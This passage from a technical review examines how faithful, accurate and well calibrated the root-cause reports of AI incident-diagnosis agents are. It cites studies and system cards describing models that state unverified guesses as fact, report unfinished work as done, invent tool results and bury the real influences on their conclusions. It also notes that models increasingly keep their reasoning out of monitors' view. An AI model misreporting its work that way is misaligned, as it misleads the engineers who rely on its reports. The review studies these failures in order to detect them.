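The unusual but valid approaches should not count as luck, and leaving them out would reduce the overall rate from 10.7% to about 9.4%. Some of the short runs may also have been easy fixes that a capable model got right without a test. The partial fixes are more worrying, because they left part of the problem in the code and still passed.

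The study measured fixes, so its percentages do not apply directly to root-cause reports. But it gives readers reason to check how a coding agent reached its fix before believing its account of the bug. If the agent tried five changes and the fifth passed, the passing test is evidence that the change works, but the agent may have made up its explanation afterwards to fit that change.

### What makes an explanation useful for a repair

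Porbeck and colleagues studied the written explanations themselves. They took 12 bugs from a public collection of Java bugs and rewrote them in Python, so that the models would be less likely to remember the fixes. They then asked three inexpensive models to explain each failure, giving them different combinations of eight kinds of material, including the code, the failing test, the error message, the code's documentation, and extracts of the lines most likely to be involved. In total they tried 93 combinations and scored each explanation on six yes-or-no criteria:

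- It is easy to read.
- It identifies the right problem.
- It gives a clear chain from cause to failure.
- It suggests a concrete next step.
- It refers to specific places in the code.
- It is brief.

A fixed rule scored readability and counted references to the code, and a language model judged the other four criteria. To check the judge, Porbeck and colleagues had 12 people with software backgrounds rate 24 of the explanations. The three models tested as judges agreed with individual people, on average, 86% of the time on the right problem, 88% on the next step, 74% on the causal chain, and 58% on brevity. They were also more lenient, passing an average of 93% of the causal chains while people passed 78%, so an explanation that scores highly with such a judge may still have gaps in its reasoning that a person would notice.

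The material in the prompt made a large difference to the score. For DeepSeek-V3.2, adding the code to a small set of other material raised the score by about one point out of six, and adding the failing test raised it nearly as much. Adding the documentation lowered it by about half a point. GPT-5 mini gained mainly from the extracts, so the best choice of material depends on the model.

Repairs succeeded more often when the explanations were better. When DeepSeek-V3.2 worked from combinations of three kinds of material, 89% of its repairs passed the test if the explanation scored in the top quarter, but only 34% passed if it scored in the bottom quarter. With no explanation, 50% passed, so a poor explanation may be worse than none, though the 50% figure comes from only 36 attempts. Part of the gap between the top and bottom quarters is probably due to some bugs being easier both to explain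 and to fix.

The results also show that grounding is hard to measure with a simple rule. An explanation passed the criterion on code references if it mentioned at least two lines or functions, even if they were unrelated to the failure. This criterion predicted successful repairs less well than the criteria on the problem, the causal chain and the next step.

Porbeck and colleagues use "faithful" to mean that an explanation matches the code and the tests. They did not examine whether the explanation describes how the model reached its conclusion.

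### Why a report can differ from the run behind it

An agent usually writes its report after it has finished investigating. In the study by Lu and colleagues, a final prompt told the agent to review the evidence it had collected and state a root cause and a path in a fixed format. By then the agent may have settled on an answer, and it can easily select the findings that support that answer and leave out the dead ends. The report may explain the incident better than the agent's actual reasoning did, but it can give a false impression of how the agent reached its answer.

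A model also has no reliable way to check why it made an earlier choice. It can reread the text of the run, but that text doesn't include the internal calculations that produced each step. For example, a model might flag a release at 14:02 as suspicious because similar incidents in its training data often began with a release. It might never write that down, and its report would then give a different reason.

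Researchers can test a report's faithfulness by comparing it with the trajectory, by removing evidence it cites, or by planting a hint. Each test can expose an unfaithful report, but none can prove that a report is faithful.

### Comparing the report with the trajectory

The trajectory shows what the agent looked at and in what order, so a reader can check the report's account of the investigation against it. If the report on the invented incident says the agent checked the database's disk and ruled it out, but the trajectory contains no query about the disk, the claim is false. If the agent named the release in its third message but didn't open the database's records until its ninth, the records did not lead it to the release.

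Researchers have automated parts of this check for root-cause reports. *From Structured Graphs to Unstructured Evidence* (2026) uses a simple version that counts how many component names and other identifiers in an agent's answer never appeared in any earlier tool result. A name that no tool returned is probably invented. This catches made-up components easily, but it misses false claims about real ones, such as "the payment service ran out of memory" when the agent had only seen its retries.

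*GSAR* (2026) proposes a finer check, in which each claim in a diagnostic report has a label for its type of support and a link to any evidence. A claim that matches a tool's output gets more weight than one based on inference or general knowledge of the field. In the invented incident, "the limit fell to 10 at 14:02" could match a tool's output, while "requests then queued for a connection" might be an inference. Both may be true, but an engineer can see from the labels which one still needs checking.

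*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* applies a broader check to 3,073 investigations by older open-weight models. A GPT-5 judge looked for 16 kinds of faulty reasoning. The most common group included evidence the agent had made up, weak evidence, unsupported causal claims, and events placed in the wrong order. Two of the researchers checked 30 of the investigations, with a kappa of 0.92, so the judge's labels appear reliable, although the sample is small.

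Another approach is to record the reasoning during the investigation, to rely less on an account written afterwards. In *JustDiag!*, Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a system that keeps a running list of the evidence, the competing explanations, any conflicts between them, and the next things to check. They tested it on 66 real incidents and scored the final answer separately from the process. Such a record makes it harder for an agent to drop an inconvenient finding unnoticed. But a model still writes the record, so an entry such as "rejected because the disk was healthy" may not be the real reason for the rejection.

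Any comparison with the agent's trajectory is limited because the agent's messages about its own reasoning may be incomplete. The record of tool calls is reliable, since the harness keeps it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and have become better at following instructions to control what their reasoning shows. Visible reasoning can still reveal a great deal, and an admission such as "I'm guessing from the release time" is worth taking seriously, but the lack of one is weak evidence that the agent didn't guess.

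### Removing evidence and running the agent again

If an agent's answer depends on a piece of evidence, hiding that evidence should sometimes change the answer. In the invented incident, an evaluator could hide the database's log of exhausted connections and rerun the agent several times. If the agent names the connection limit as the cause just as often, the log was probably not essential, even if the agent's report cites it.

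Rerunning an agent without the log can mislead in two ways. The agent might reach the same answer from other evidence, such as a chart of waiting requests, even though it relied on the log the first time. It might also change its answer for reasons unrelated to the log, since two runs on identical data can differ. The evaluator therefore needs several runs with the log and several without it.

Kwok and colleagues ran a small version of this test on root-cause diagnoses, using DeepSeek V4 Flash. The first time the agent opened each object on the accepted path, the harness returned an access-restricted notice instead of the object's contents. The agent changed its answer in only 2 of the 17 cases where its original answer was correct and grounded, and in none of the 3 where it was a lucky guess.

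These numbers are too small to support a conclusion. Two changes out of 17 seems low if the answers depended on the hidden evidence, but the agent could often have found the same information elsewhere. Kwok and colleagues also did not repeat the runs without hiding anything, so the two changes could be chance. They conclude that evidence recall shows which objects an agent looked at, but not which ones its answer needed. The test hid evidence on the benchmark's accepted path rather than the evidence each report cited, so it did not directly measure whether the reports were faithful.

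*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* describes a larger experiment that removed whole categories of telemetry. Without metrics, accuracy in locating the fault typically fell by 7 to 15 percentage points. Without logs, accuracy in identifying the type of fault fell by up to 13 points. Removing traces often improved the results, apparently because the models relied too heavily on which service had called which and missed other connections, such as two services running on the same machine. The experiment shows which data the models used well, but not whether any particular report gave the real reason for its answer.

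Researchers in other fields have used the test more directly. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) covers models that sort alerts about possible money laundering and explain their decisions. The researchers removed an important piece of evidence and checked whether the model changed its explanation and citations to match. A model with document retrieval alone scored 0.57 for faithfulness, while a version that also had to check what would change its decision scored 0.76. This suggests that an agent's design can make its explanations more faithful, although the same gain may not appear with telemetry.

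*Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed one type of evidence from a patient's case and had the model score the same possible diagnoses again. Removing evidence about the skin more often changed the scores of rival diagnoses than lowered the score of the correct one. Evidence can matter because it rules something out, so an evaluator who hides a chart of a healthy disk should check whether the agent now rates a disk fault as more likely, even if it still ranks the connection limit first.

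### Planting a hint

In the remaining test, an evaluator adds a hint that could sway the agent, then checks whether the report mentions using it. Turpin and colleagues introduced an influential version in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave other reasons, which often sounded plausible. The models in that study are now very old, but it remains important because it showed that a convincing explanation could leave out what had changed the answer.

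An evaluator could easily run the same test on the invented incident by adding a chat message in which an engineer writes "I bet it's the payment service again". The agent would then run 20 times with the message and 20 times without it. If it wrongly blames the payment service in 12 runs with the message and 2 without, the message probably caused about ten of the wrong answers. If only three of the 12 reports mention the message, then about seven omit something that influenced their conclusion.

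A correct hint would be just as informative. During a real outage, engineers often post their theories in a shared channel that the agent can read. If one of them suggests the connection limit as the cause and the agent then reports it as an independent finding, the team may think it has two pieces of evidence when it has only one.

Some DataTrace tasks include something close to a planted hint, a misleading issue-tracker entry that points to a harmless part of the system, such as the dashboard's own query, as the cause. The benchmark scores whether the agent finds the true cause, but it does not check whether an agent that blames the wrong part discloses in its report that the entry influenced it.

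None of the root-cause studies discussed here measured how often reports conceal the influence of a hint. Researchers have most often tested root-cause reports by comparing them with the trajectory, while the evidence for the removal test is a pilot with 17 grounded answers. A company that wants to know how faithful its own agent's reports are would have to run the hint and removal tests itself. It could start with incidents it has already solved, since it would know the right answer and could control what the agent sees.

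## How diagnoses go wrong

In most incidents, some piece of telemetry would settle the diagnosis, such as a record showing that the database's connection limit fell at 14:02. An agent that reaches the wrong answer may never have looked for this evidence, may have misread it, or may have let an earlier conclusion override it. Anyone trying to improve the agent needs to know which happened, because more data won't help if the agent misreads the data it already has.

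Lu and colleagues sorted failed runs this way, using the 154 in which ThinkDepth.ai named the wrong service (50 with Sonnet 4.6 and 104 with Qwen3.5 Plus). They compared the agent's queries and reasoning with the evidence that would have confirmed the true cause. Two researchers separately coded every run using a list of 12 errors and chose exactly the same errors for 144 runs. A run can contain several errors. The table shows six of the 12, with an example of how each might appear in a report on the invented shopping-site incident.

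| Decisive evidence | Error | Sonnet | Qwen | Example in a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never looked for | No test of the claimed link between two services | 54.0% | 68.3% | "Payment's retries overloaded cart" (the agent never examined the calls between them) |
| Never looked for | No comparison with a healthy period | 26.0% | 51.9% | "The database logged 40 slow queries" (it logs 40 in any hour) |
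| Misread | Silence taken for health | 30.0% | 44.2% | "The database was nearly idle, so it was healthy" |
| Misread | Loudest signal taken for the cause | 42.0% | 32.7% | "Payment's retries rose the most, so payment is the root cause" |
| Misread | Caller and callee confused | 86.0% | 61.5% | "Cart's calls to inventory timed out, so cart is faulty" |
| Overridden | Early hypothesis kept despite conflicting evidence | 28.0% | 34.6% | "Payment is the cause, and cart's earlier errors are probably a logging delay" |

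These percentages cover only failed runs, and Sonnet failed less than half as often as Qwen on the same 500 incidents. Sonnet confused caller and callee in 43 failed runs, compared with 64 for Qwen. The 86% means that most of Sonnet's failures include this mistake, not that Sonnet is more prone to it than Qwen.

### Evidence the agent never looked for

The agents' most common omission was failing to examine the calls between two services before claiming that a fault had spread from one to the other. In the invented incident, an agent that suspects the payment service could look at its calls to the cart service. It would see that cart stopped responding before the retries began, so the retries could not have started the problem.

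Qwen also tended to neglect whole kinds of evidence. In 63.5% of its failures, it never checked the resources or restarts of any specific component, compared with 34.0% for Sonnet. Across all runs, Sonnet checked the resources of a specific component in 82.8% and Qwen in 16.6%. Qwen kept returning to traces and logs instead, and about once per investigation it made five trace queries in a row. This hurt its accuracy most where the evidence was in the metrics. Qwen found 75% of resource faults and Sonnet 94%, but on faults in web requests the two were about equal, at 88% and 87%.

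An agent can reach the right service without examining it properly. In one failed run, the agent reached the faulty service at steps 37 to 40 but did not read its metrics. It then went back to the symptom and named the affected service as the cause. In another failed run, with a different model, a disk fault in a storage program had slowed the services that depended on it. The agent never looked at the storage program and instead blamed an advertising service whose telemetry is always noisy.

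Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, found similar gaps in a different agent. They ran OpenRCA's RCA-agent on all 335 benchmark cases with each of five models, for 1,675 runs in total. An AI system answered yes-or-no questions about the errors in each run, and the researchers verified its classifications. In 63.9% of runs, the agent skipped a relevant component or metric, even though its prompt listed the candidates. For example, it might study processor use and never query the network. In 26.9% of runs, it relied on a single kind of telemetry, usually metrics.

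Some agents barely investigate before giving a diagnosis. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, the agents could query a map of which system components depend on each other. When working step by step, the smaller of two Qwen 3 models queried the map in only 23.4% of its runs, while the other models averaged about 94.5%. Without the map, it had to guess how the failure had spread, and the path in its first answer existed on the map in only 1% of cases.

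A diagnosis can still be correct when the agent has skipped a check. Lu and colleagues applied their list of errors to a second benchmark of 57 incidents, using six agents and two models. Wrong runs contained 3.29 kinds of error on average, compared with 0.71 in correct runs. If an engineer finds one skipped check in a trajectory, the sensible response is to make that check, but finding three or four is a good reason to distrust the conclusion.

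### Evidence the agent misread

When a call goes unanswered, the caller usually records the error. In the invented incident, cart's log therefore fills with timeouts even though the problem starts further down the chain. Response times can mislead in the same way, because cart's response time includes its wait for inventory.

Low readings can also be misleading. The inventory database looks idle because most requests are queuing for a connection and never reach it. A low reading may mean that a component is healthy or that a failure is keeping requests from reaching it. To tell which, an agent can compare the reading with the component's normal traffic. A database that usually handles thousands of queries a minute and now handles a few hundred is not healthy, even if it logs no errors.

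The most common error Kim and colleagues found was misreading data, which occurred in 71.2% of their runs. The agent gave the data it retrieved a coherent interpretation that the numbers did not support. Every model's rate was between 66.9% and 79.5%.

An agent can also mistake a rising number for the cause of a failure when it is an effect. Palcuie describes a recurring type of outage at Anthropic that involves a cache, which stores intermediate results so that the servers don't have to process the same text repeatedly. When the servers lose this cache, they have to process many prompts again. On a graph, the number of requests roughly doubles just as errors appear, and later both fall together. Each time Palcuie showed Claude such a graph, it diagnosed a shortage of capacity and recommended more servers. The extra load resulted from losing the cache, much as payment's retries result from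 cart's failure.

Palcuie corrected Claude on this six or seven times. A note in Claude's standing instructions helped it recognize this pattern, but it still mistook correlation for causation elsewhere. Palcuie adds that engineers new to the team readily accept the capacity explanation because they haven't seen the earlier outages.

In the same talk, Palcuie describes a problem that Claude handled very well because it could look up the facts. On New Year's Eve, Claude traced a burst of server errors to code that handles images, then noticed that each failing request contained exactly 22 images. The requests came from about 200 accounts, out of roughly 4,000 created in the same period, most of which had never been used. Claude concluded that the errors were a sign of fraud, whereas Palcuie would have filed them as an ordinary bug. Both anecdotes come from an employee of the company that sells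 the model, but they fit the pattern in the failure studies. Claude could establish each step in the fraud case with a query, but no single reading on the cache graph showed which change had caused the other.

### Mistaking the start of the data for the start of the incident

An agent can also misjudge when an incident began. Gopal and Krishnan noticed in July 2026 that their agent often placed the start of a fault at the edge of the 30 minutes of telemetry it had received, where no fault in the benchmark can begin. On one deployment of the online market, 44% of its predicted start times fell there. The agent was following a fixed five-step procedure: list the anomalies, group them, analyze each group, select a cause, and review the choice. When Gopal and Krishnan removed the procedure, the share fell to 24%.

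They suspected one rule in the selection step, which told the agent to prefer the earliest anomaly. On a second deployment, they deleted only that rule.

| Second deployment, 78 cases | With the rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Start times at the edge of the window | 53% | 15% |
| Median error in the start time | 700 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Cases with every requested item correct | 11 | 19 |

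An earlier anomaly may have nothing to do with the failure, so the rule can mislead the agent even though a cause has to come before its effects. Gopal and Krishnan suggest that the first readings in a window often show lingering effects of the previous fault, since the benchmark's faults follow each other closely, but they did not test this explanation. They also ran the agent only once without the rule, and it got 3 cases wrong that it had previously solved. The change in start times is still large enough to show that a plausible instruction can cause a systematic error.

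In the invented incident, such a mistake could wrongly exclude the real cause. Suppose the telemetry begins at 13:50, when the site is still a little slow after an unrelated problem. A report that dates the outage to 13:50 would seem to rule out the 14:02 release, because the release came later. When a report puts the start in the first minute of the data, an engineer should check earlier data to see whether the anomaly had already begun.

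### Conclusions that override the evidence

An agent may find the evidence, read it correctly, and still keep an explanation that conflicts with it. Lu and colleagues saw this in about a third of failed runs. Agents may also stop investigating too soon. In 39.9% of the runs Kim and colleagues studied, the agent mistook a symptom for the cause without tracing it further, and in 18.6% it accepted a finding without checking it against another source.

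*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* gives the best evidence of which reasoning errors matter most. The researchers ran six models through 48,000 simulated scenarios. Using the sample that the GPT-5 judge had checked, they compared how often diagnoses were right with and without each of the 16 types of error. Four types were the clearest signs of a wrong answer:

- settling on one hypothesis early and neglecting others
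- repeating the same steps without making progress
- choosing evidence arbitrarily
- failing to revise a claim after contrary evidence.

Each of these errors was associated with a drop in accuracy of at least 15 percentage points, and at least 45% in relative terms. For example, an agent might be right 30% of the time without the error and 15% of the time with it. The study does not show that these errors caused the wrong answers, since a hard incident could make an agent both repeat itself and fail. They are still useful warning signs, because a reader can spot them in a trajectory without knowing the true cause.

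Relying on weak evidence and blaming a component that had only observed a symptom were sometimes associated with higher accuracy, so these two errors were misleading as warnings of a wrong diagnosis. The researchers attribute this to the task, which required three hypotheses from every run. An agent that was sure of one explanation had to invent two more, and the judge counted an error in any of them. A company that asks its agent for a ranked list should therefore let it return a single candidate when it has only one.

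### When a person suggests the cause

Agents also pick up early hypotheses from people. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) reports that, in a general test of causal reasoning, models that had correctly rejected a flawed causal claim often withdrew the rejection when a user challenged it. In an outage, such a claim may come from whoever reports the problem.

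*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl et al., 2026) examined 12 past incidents involving Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Six of the incident reports included a suspected cause. The study compared a single agent that read the whole report with a system of several AI analysts working in separate sessions. One of these analysts received the suspected cause and had to look for evidence for and against it. The others saw only a neutral description of the symptoms.

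In one incident, a truck that was supposed to stop at the edge of a ramp sometimes drove onto it. The component that searches for dangerous terrain runs only when the truck is below a certain speed, and it lacked hysteresis, a margin that stops a control from switching back and forth around a threshold. When the truck briefly exceeded its speed limit, the search switched off and the truck did not detect the edge. The person who reported the incident had seen the truck speeding and thought the speed control was what lacked hysteresis. All three of the single agent's hypotheses followed this theory and missed the defect. In the other system, an analyst that had never seen the theory found the defect, but the system ranked that answer third because only one analyst had reached it.

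The single agent did not always start with the reporter's suspicion. In another incident, the reporter suspected the place where a truck was unloading, but the agent identified the faulty function in its first hypothesis and turned to the reporter's idea only in its third.

Hiding the theory from every analyst would also have been a mistake. In a third incident, only the analyst given the reporter's theory found the fully correct cause, and two human experts both gave its answer the highest mark. The person who reports a problem may know something the telemetry doesn't show.

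These are individual cases, and Seegers and colleagues did not rerun the single agent without the theory. The agent might have missed the ramp defect anyway. The system with several analysts also cost about nine times as much, a median of $8.69 per incident compared with $0.94, so part of its advantage may come from doing more work. A cheaper precaution is to run an ordinary agent with and without the suggested cause, as in the hint test, and, if the two diagnoses differ, look for evidence that distinguishes between them.

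### Where the three classifications agree and differ

The three studies use different lists of errors and count them in different ways, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

| Study | Runs classified | What the agent received | Most common errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 154, all wrong | Raw telemetry to query | Caller and callee confused, links between services untested |
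| *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* | 3,073, right and wrong | Ready-made alerts and a map of the system | Claims with invented, weak or contradictory support |
| Kim and colleagues | 1,675, nearly all at least partly wrong | Raw telemetry, through a second model that wrote code | Data misread, search incomplete |

All three found that agents often had relevant data but drew the wrong conclusion from it. They also all describe agents that named a component as the cause because it showed a symptom, and agents that stopped considering alternatives too early. These errors appeared in different systems and with models from several companies, so a buyer should expect them in a new agent too. Most of the models are now old, and current ones probably make these errors less often.

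Some of the differences come from what each agent had to do. Failures to search for evidence are prominent in the two studies where agents queried raw telemetry. They matter less in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, where a program had already extracted the anomalies. Only Kim and colleagues report many communication failures, because RCA-agent separates planning from coding. In about a quarter of steps with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 mini, the code did not do what the planner had asked, but this almost never happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

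The studies also differ on where the errors come from. Kim and colleagues blame the agent's design, because misreading and incomplete searches were common with every model. But all five models ran in the same agent, so the errors could reflect either a flaw in that agent or a weakness the models share. Kim and colleagues also attribute misreading to how language models generate text. If so, it would occur in any agent.

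Lu and colleagues varied both the agent and the model on their second benchmark. The mix of errors was more alike when the same agent ran on two models (a similarity of 0.95, where 1 means identical proportions) than when the agents differed (0.77). But the model matters too, since Qwen's failures in ThinkDepth.ai came more from missing evidence and Sonnet's more from misreading it. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* similarly found that errors such as going in circles varied widely between models, while errors involving specialist knowledge, such as misunderstanding a metric, were about equally common in all of them.

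### What changed when researchers tried to fix the errors

Kim and colleagues first tried changing the agent's instructions, using Claude Sonnet 4 on 70 of OpenRCA's bank cases. One prompt required a hypothesis for each category of metric, and another described the common errors to avoid. Neither meaningfully improved the diagnoses. Under the first prompt, the agent looked at more kinds of data but misread them about as often as before. Under the second, it acknowledged the warnings and then made the same mistakes.

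Changing how the two models communicated worked better. In the original agent, each saw only the other's summary. Kim and colleagues let the planner see the code and its full output, including error messages, and gave the coding model the planner's full analysis. Communication errors fell with all four models tested, by up to 15 percentage points, and runs took 22.3% less time. Accuracy improved only slightly. GPT-5 mini went from 0 to 2 fully correct diagnoses out of 41, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 1 to 3. Both gains could be due to chance.

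The added checks that Lu and colleagues tested made seven kinds of error less common on the second benchmark, but did not reduce confusion between caller and callee.

Specific knowledge about the system may do more to prevent misreadings. Gopal and Krishnan had a model turn their earlier review of 70 diagnoses, all from the first deployment, into rules about which readings distinguish one fault from another. Each rule had to cite a particular reading, log entry or trace. On the second deployment, which has the same design and fault types, the rules raised the number of fully correct diagnoses from 11 to 28 out of 78. With a control set of rules, which a model wrote from the names of the faults and metrics alone, the number was 15.

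A company could write similar rules from its own solved incidents. In the shopping-site example, a rule could have the agent check the number of open connections whenever the database is idle but the services that depend on it are failing. Palcuie's experience with the cache suggests that such a rule will prevent misdiagnoses in the situation it describes but won't help the agent tell cause from coincidence in other situations.

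## What an agent's confidence is worth

A reader can judge how confident a diagnosis is from its wording, any stated probability, and how often repeated runs of the agent reach the same answer. These signals can conflict. For example, a report on the invented incident might include the unhedged sentence "the payment service caused the outage" and a stated confidence of 60%, while the agent names the payment service as the cause in only two of five runs.

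Wording is the least useful of these signals because a model can write a definite sentence about something it never checked. A probability is easier to test, since an engineer can compare it with how often the agent is right.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely an agent's confidence in its diagnoses matches how often they are right. For example, an agent that states 90% confidence in each of 100 diagnoses but gets 70 of them right is overconfident.

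Calibration gap = 90% stated − 70% right = 20 percentage points

This agent is overconfident. With 100 diagnoses, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If new incidents resemble the old ones, an engineer could read this agent's "90%" as "70%".

An agent's average confidence can match its overall accuracy even when its confidence is far off for particular types of failure. Suppose an agent states 70% confidence in every diagnosis, and correctly diagnoses 95% of crashes and 45% of slowdowns. If crashes and slowdowns are equally common, the agent is right 70% of the time and looks perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence is 25 points too low for crashes and 25 points too high for slowdowns.

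The gap between stated confidence and accuracy also depends on who decides which diagnoses are right. In the study of Volvo's mining trucks, Seegers and colleagues asked two experts to rate the system's top three hypotheses for each of 12 incidents. One expert accepted a hypothesis in 9 incidents and the other in 4. A stated confidence of 75% would match the first result and be 42 points too high for the second.

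### Declining the least certain cases

A company can withhold an agent's diagnosis when confidence is low and leave the incident to an engineer. This reduces coverage, the share of incidents that get a diagnosis, but should raise accuracy on the rest. Suppose the agent's confidence still averages 90% over 100 diagnoses but now varies between them:

| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Right |
|---|---|---|
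| 95% | 40 | 36 (90%) |
| 90% | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| 85% | 40 | 20 (50%) |

The company can then choose how many diagnoses to accept:

| Diagnoses accepted | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 90% confidence or more | 60% | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| 95% confidence only | 40% | 36 | 4 | 90% |

The strictest rule avoids 26 wrong diagnoses but also discards 34 right ones.

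Declining the less confident diagnoses works here, even though every stated figure is too high, because the more confident diagnoses are right more often. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that accuracy on the accepted answers depends only on how the confidence scores rank the answers. Replacing 95%, 90% and 85% with the true rates of 90%, 70% and 50% would leave the second table unchanged. An agent that reports 70% confidence in every diagnosis, and is right 70% of the time, is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which diagnoses to decline.

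Calibration matters when a company sets its confidence threshold by weighing the work saved by right diagnoses against the work wasted by wrong ones. Suppose a wrong diagnosis wastes three times as much work as a right one saves. A diagnosis is then worth acting on only if its chance of being right is above 75%. If the company takes the stated confidence at face value, all 100 diagnoses pass, and acting on them produces a net loss (70 − 3 × 30 = −20). Acting only on those with a stated confidence of 95% produces a net gain (36 − 3 × 4 = 24).

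A threshold chosen from a few past incidents may have performed well on them by chance. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) gives a more careful method, designed for general question answering. For each possible threshold, the method measures the error rate on cases with known answers and calculates how high the true rate could plausibly be. It then picks the loosest threshold for which this upper estimate is acceptable.

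In the example, 4 of the 40 diagnoses in the 95% group are wrong, or 10%. With so few cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence), so a company that tolerates at most 10% could not yet rely on this threshold. Even with no errors, it would need 29 accepted cases to bring that upper limit below 10%. The guarantee also stops holding if the company's systems change enough that new incidents no longer resemble the old ones.

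### Inventing a cause when nothing is broken

On ORCA-Bench, the best model found every cause in about a quarter of incidents. Gong and colleagues report that leading models blamed an implausible cause in up to 40% of incidents, though this rate doesn't measure how confident the agents sounded. An implausible cause is probably worse for an engineer than a near miss, such as blaming cart instead of inventory, because a near miss at least leads to the right part of the system.

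Asking an agent about a system with no fault is a harder test of its restraint, because the right answer is that nothing is wrong. Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Causely*, tested four agents on a demonstration shop with 24 services. They asked each agent three questions while the shop was healthy and six after breaking its payment service. They ran HolmesGPT, an agent built for operations work, with two models.

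| Agent | Invented an incident (healthy shop) | Correct answers (broken shop) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0 of 3 | 6 of 6 |
| Codex | 2 of 3 | 5 of 6 |
| HolmesGPT with Claude Sonnet | 2 of 3 | 5 of 6 |
| HolmesGPT with Gemini | 0 of 3 | 5 of 6 |

Three agents did equally well on the real fault, but two of them also reported incidents that hadn't happened. A company therefore can't use an agent's accuracy on real incidents to predict what the agent will do when nothing is wrong.

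The agents based their invented incidents on real readings. Codex found connection errors in the checkout service's logs and traced them to another program's restart, which had happened 74 minutes earlier and no longer mattered. HolmesGPT with Sonnet tested its connection to checkout, but the test failed because a tool was missing from the agent's working folder. The agent concluded that checkout was not responding and described an outage across several services.

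Claude Code also took longer to investigate the healthy shop, averaging 348 seconds per question, 3.8 times as long as on the broken one, and used 7.2 times as many tokens. Dalal and colleagues suggest that an agent working from raw telemetry has no clear point to stop looking. They work for Causely, which sells a continuously updated map of a system's components and likely causes. With access to that map, the agents invented an incident in 1 of 12 answers, compared with 4 of 12 without it. This sample is too small to establish the size of the benefit.

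False alarms can make an agent unreliable even if it diagnoses real incidents fairly accurately. Suppose a company sends its agent 100 alerts, of which 80 are harmless and 20 are real incidents. The agent names a cause for all 20 incidents, 16 of them correctly, and invents a cause for 27 of the harmless alerts, about a third. Only 16 of the 47 causes it names are then correct, or 34%, although its accuracy on real incidents is 80%. A company that measures calibration should therefore include alerts that turned out to be harmless.

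### Guesses stated as facts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model, describes a review of 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly final version. Claude searched the transcripts for clear mistakes and grouped them. In 41 uses (4.6%), the model had stated an unverified guess as fact. This was the largest of the five groups for which the card gives examples. The next largest, with 16, was work the model had reported as finished or verified when it was not.

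The 4.6% includes uses that were not investigations, so it is not an error rate for diagnoses. It probably also leaves out many guesses, because the review counted only clear mistakes, and a guess that happened to be right would rarely look like a mistake.

One of the 41 cases closely resembles an incident report. A user asked the model to monitor a new release, and after a few minutes the model reported that there were no errors. It had searched for only one type of error, while 77,000 errors of another type built up under different names. Once people knew there was an incident, the model undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. It also attributed an alert to the release, although the alert went off about three and a half minutes before the release took effect. The model compared the two times only after the user questioned the claim.

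A single word can also imply a check that the model never made. In another case, the model wrote that it was "indeterminate" which of two stored credentials a program would use. The word suggests that the model had seen the result vary, but it had opened a test session without running the test.

The model was more careful in some situations than in others. When Anthropic asked for the exact command for an unfamiliar program and gave it no way to look the command up, it admitted every time that it did not know. When the user quoted a slightly wrong command from a teammate, the model was more likely than the older Claude Opus 4.8 to run the command first and correct it afterwards. When prompts asked for actions such as reading a file or querying a database but supplied no tool for doing so, it made up a result in 13% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.8. These prompts were deliberately difficult,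 but an agent may face the same situation when its connection to the logs fails.

The problem persists in later models. In tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model still often states easy-to-check guesses as facts. It gives no counts, so readers can't tell whether this has become rarer since June. On factual questions without tools, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

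### What repeated runs show

Since neither wording nor stated confidence is reliable, an engineer might run the agent again to see whether the answer changes. Bi and colleagues ran the SQL agent and Codex three times on each of the 90 RCAtlas incidents. The table groups the incidents by how many of the three runs named a true cause first. Some figures are rounded.

| Model | Right in all three runs | Right in one or two | Never right |
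|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | about 50% | 32–36% | 14–16% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | about 80% | 7–8% | about 10% |

An engineer who doesn't know the true cause can see only whether the runs agree. In the worst case, an agent gives the same wrong answer every time on the incidents it never solves. Three matching answers from Luna would then be right in about 50 of 65 cases (77%), compared with 69% for a single run. Three from Sol would be right in about 80 of 90 (89%), compared with 84–87%. Agreement is a better guide than this if the wrong answers vary, but it can add less with Sol, the stronger model, because its single runs are already nearly as accurate.

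Disagreement between runs is more informative. If an incident has one cause and three runs name three different components, at least two of the runs are wrong, and the engineer can tell this without knowing the actual cause.

Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, repeated runs many more times on fewer problems. They worked at Westermo, a company that makes network equipment and tests its software every night. They took two real test failures and ran a single agent and a team of specialized agents 30 times on each, producing 120 reports. A language model then grouped the reports that reached similar conclusions from similar evidence:

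Consistency = reports in the largest group ÷ 30

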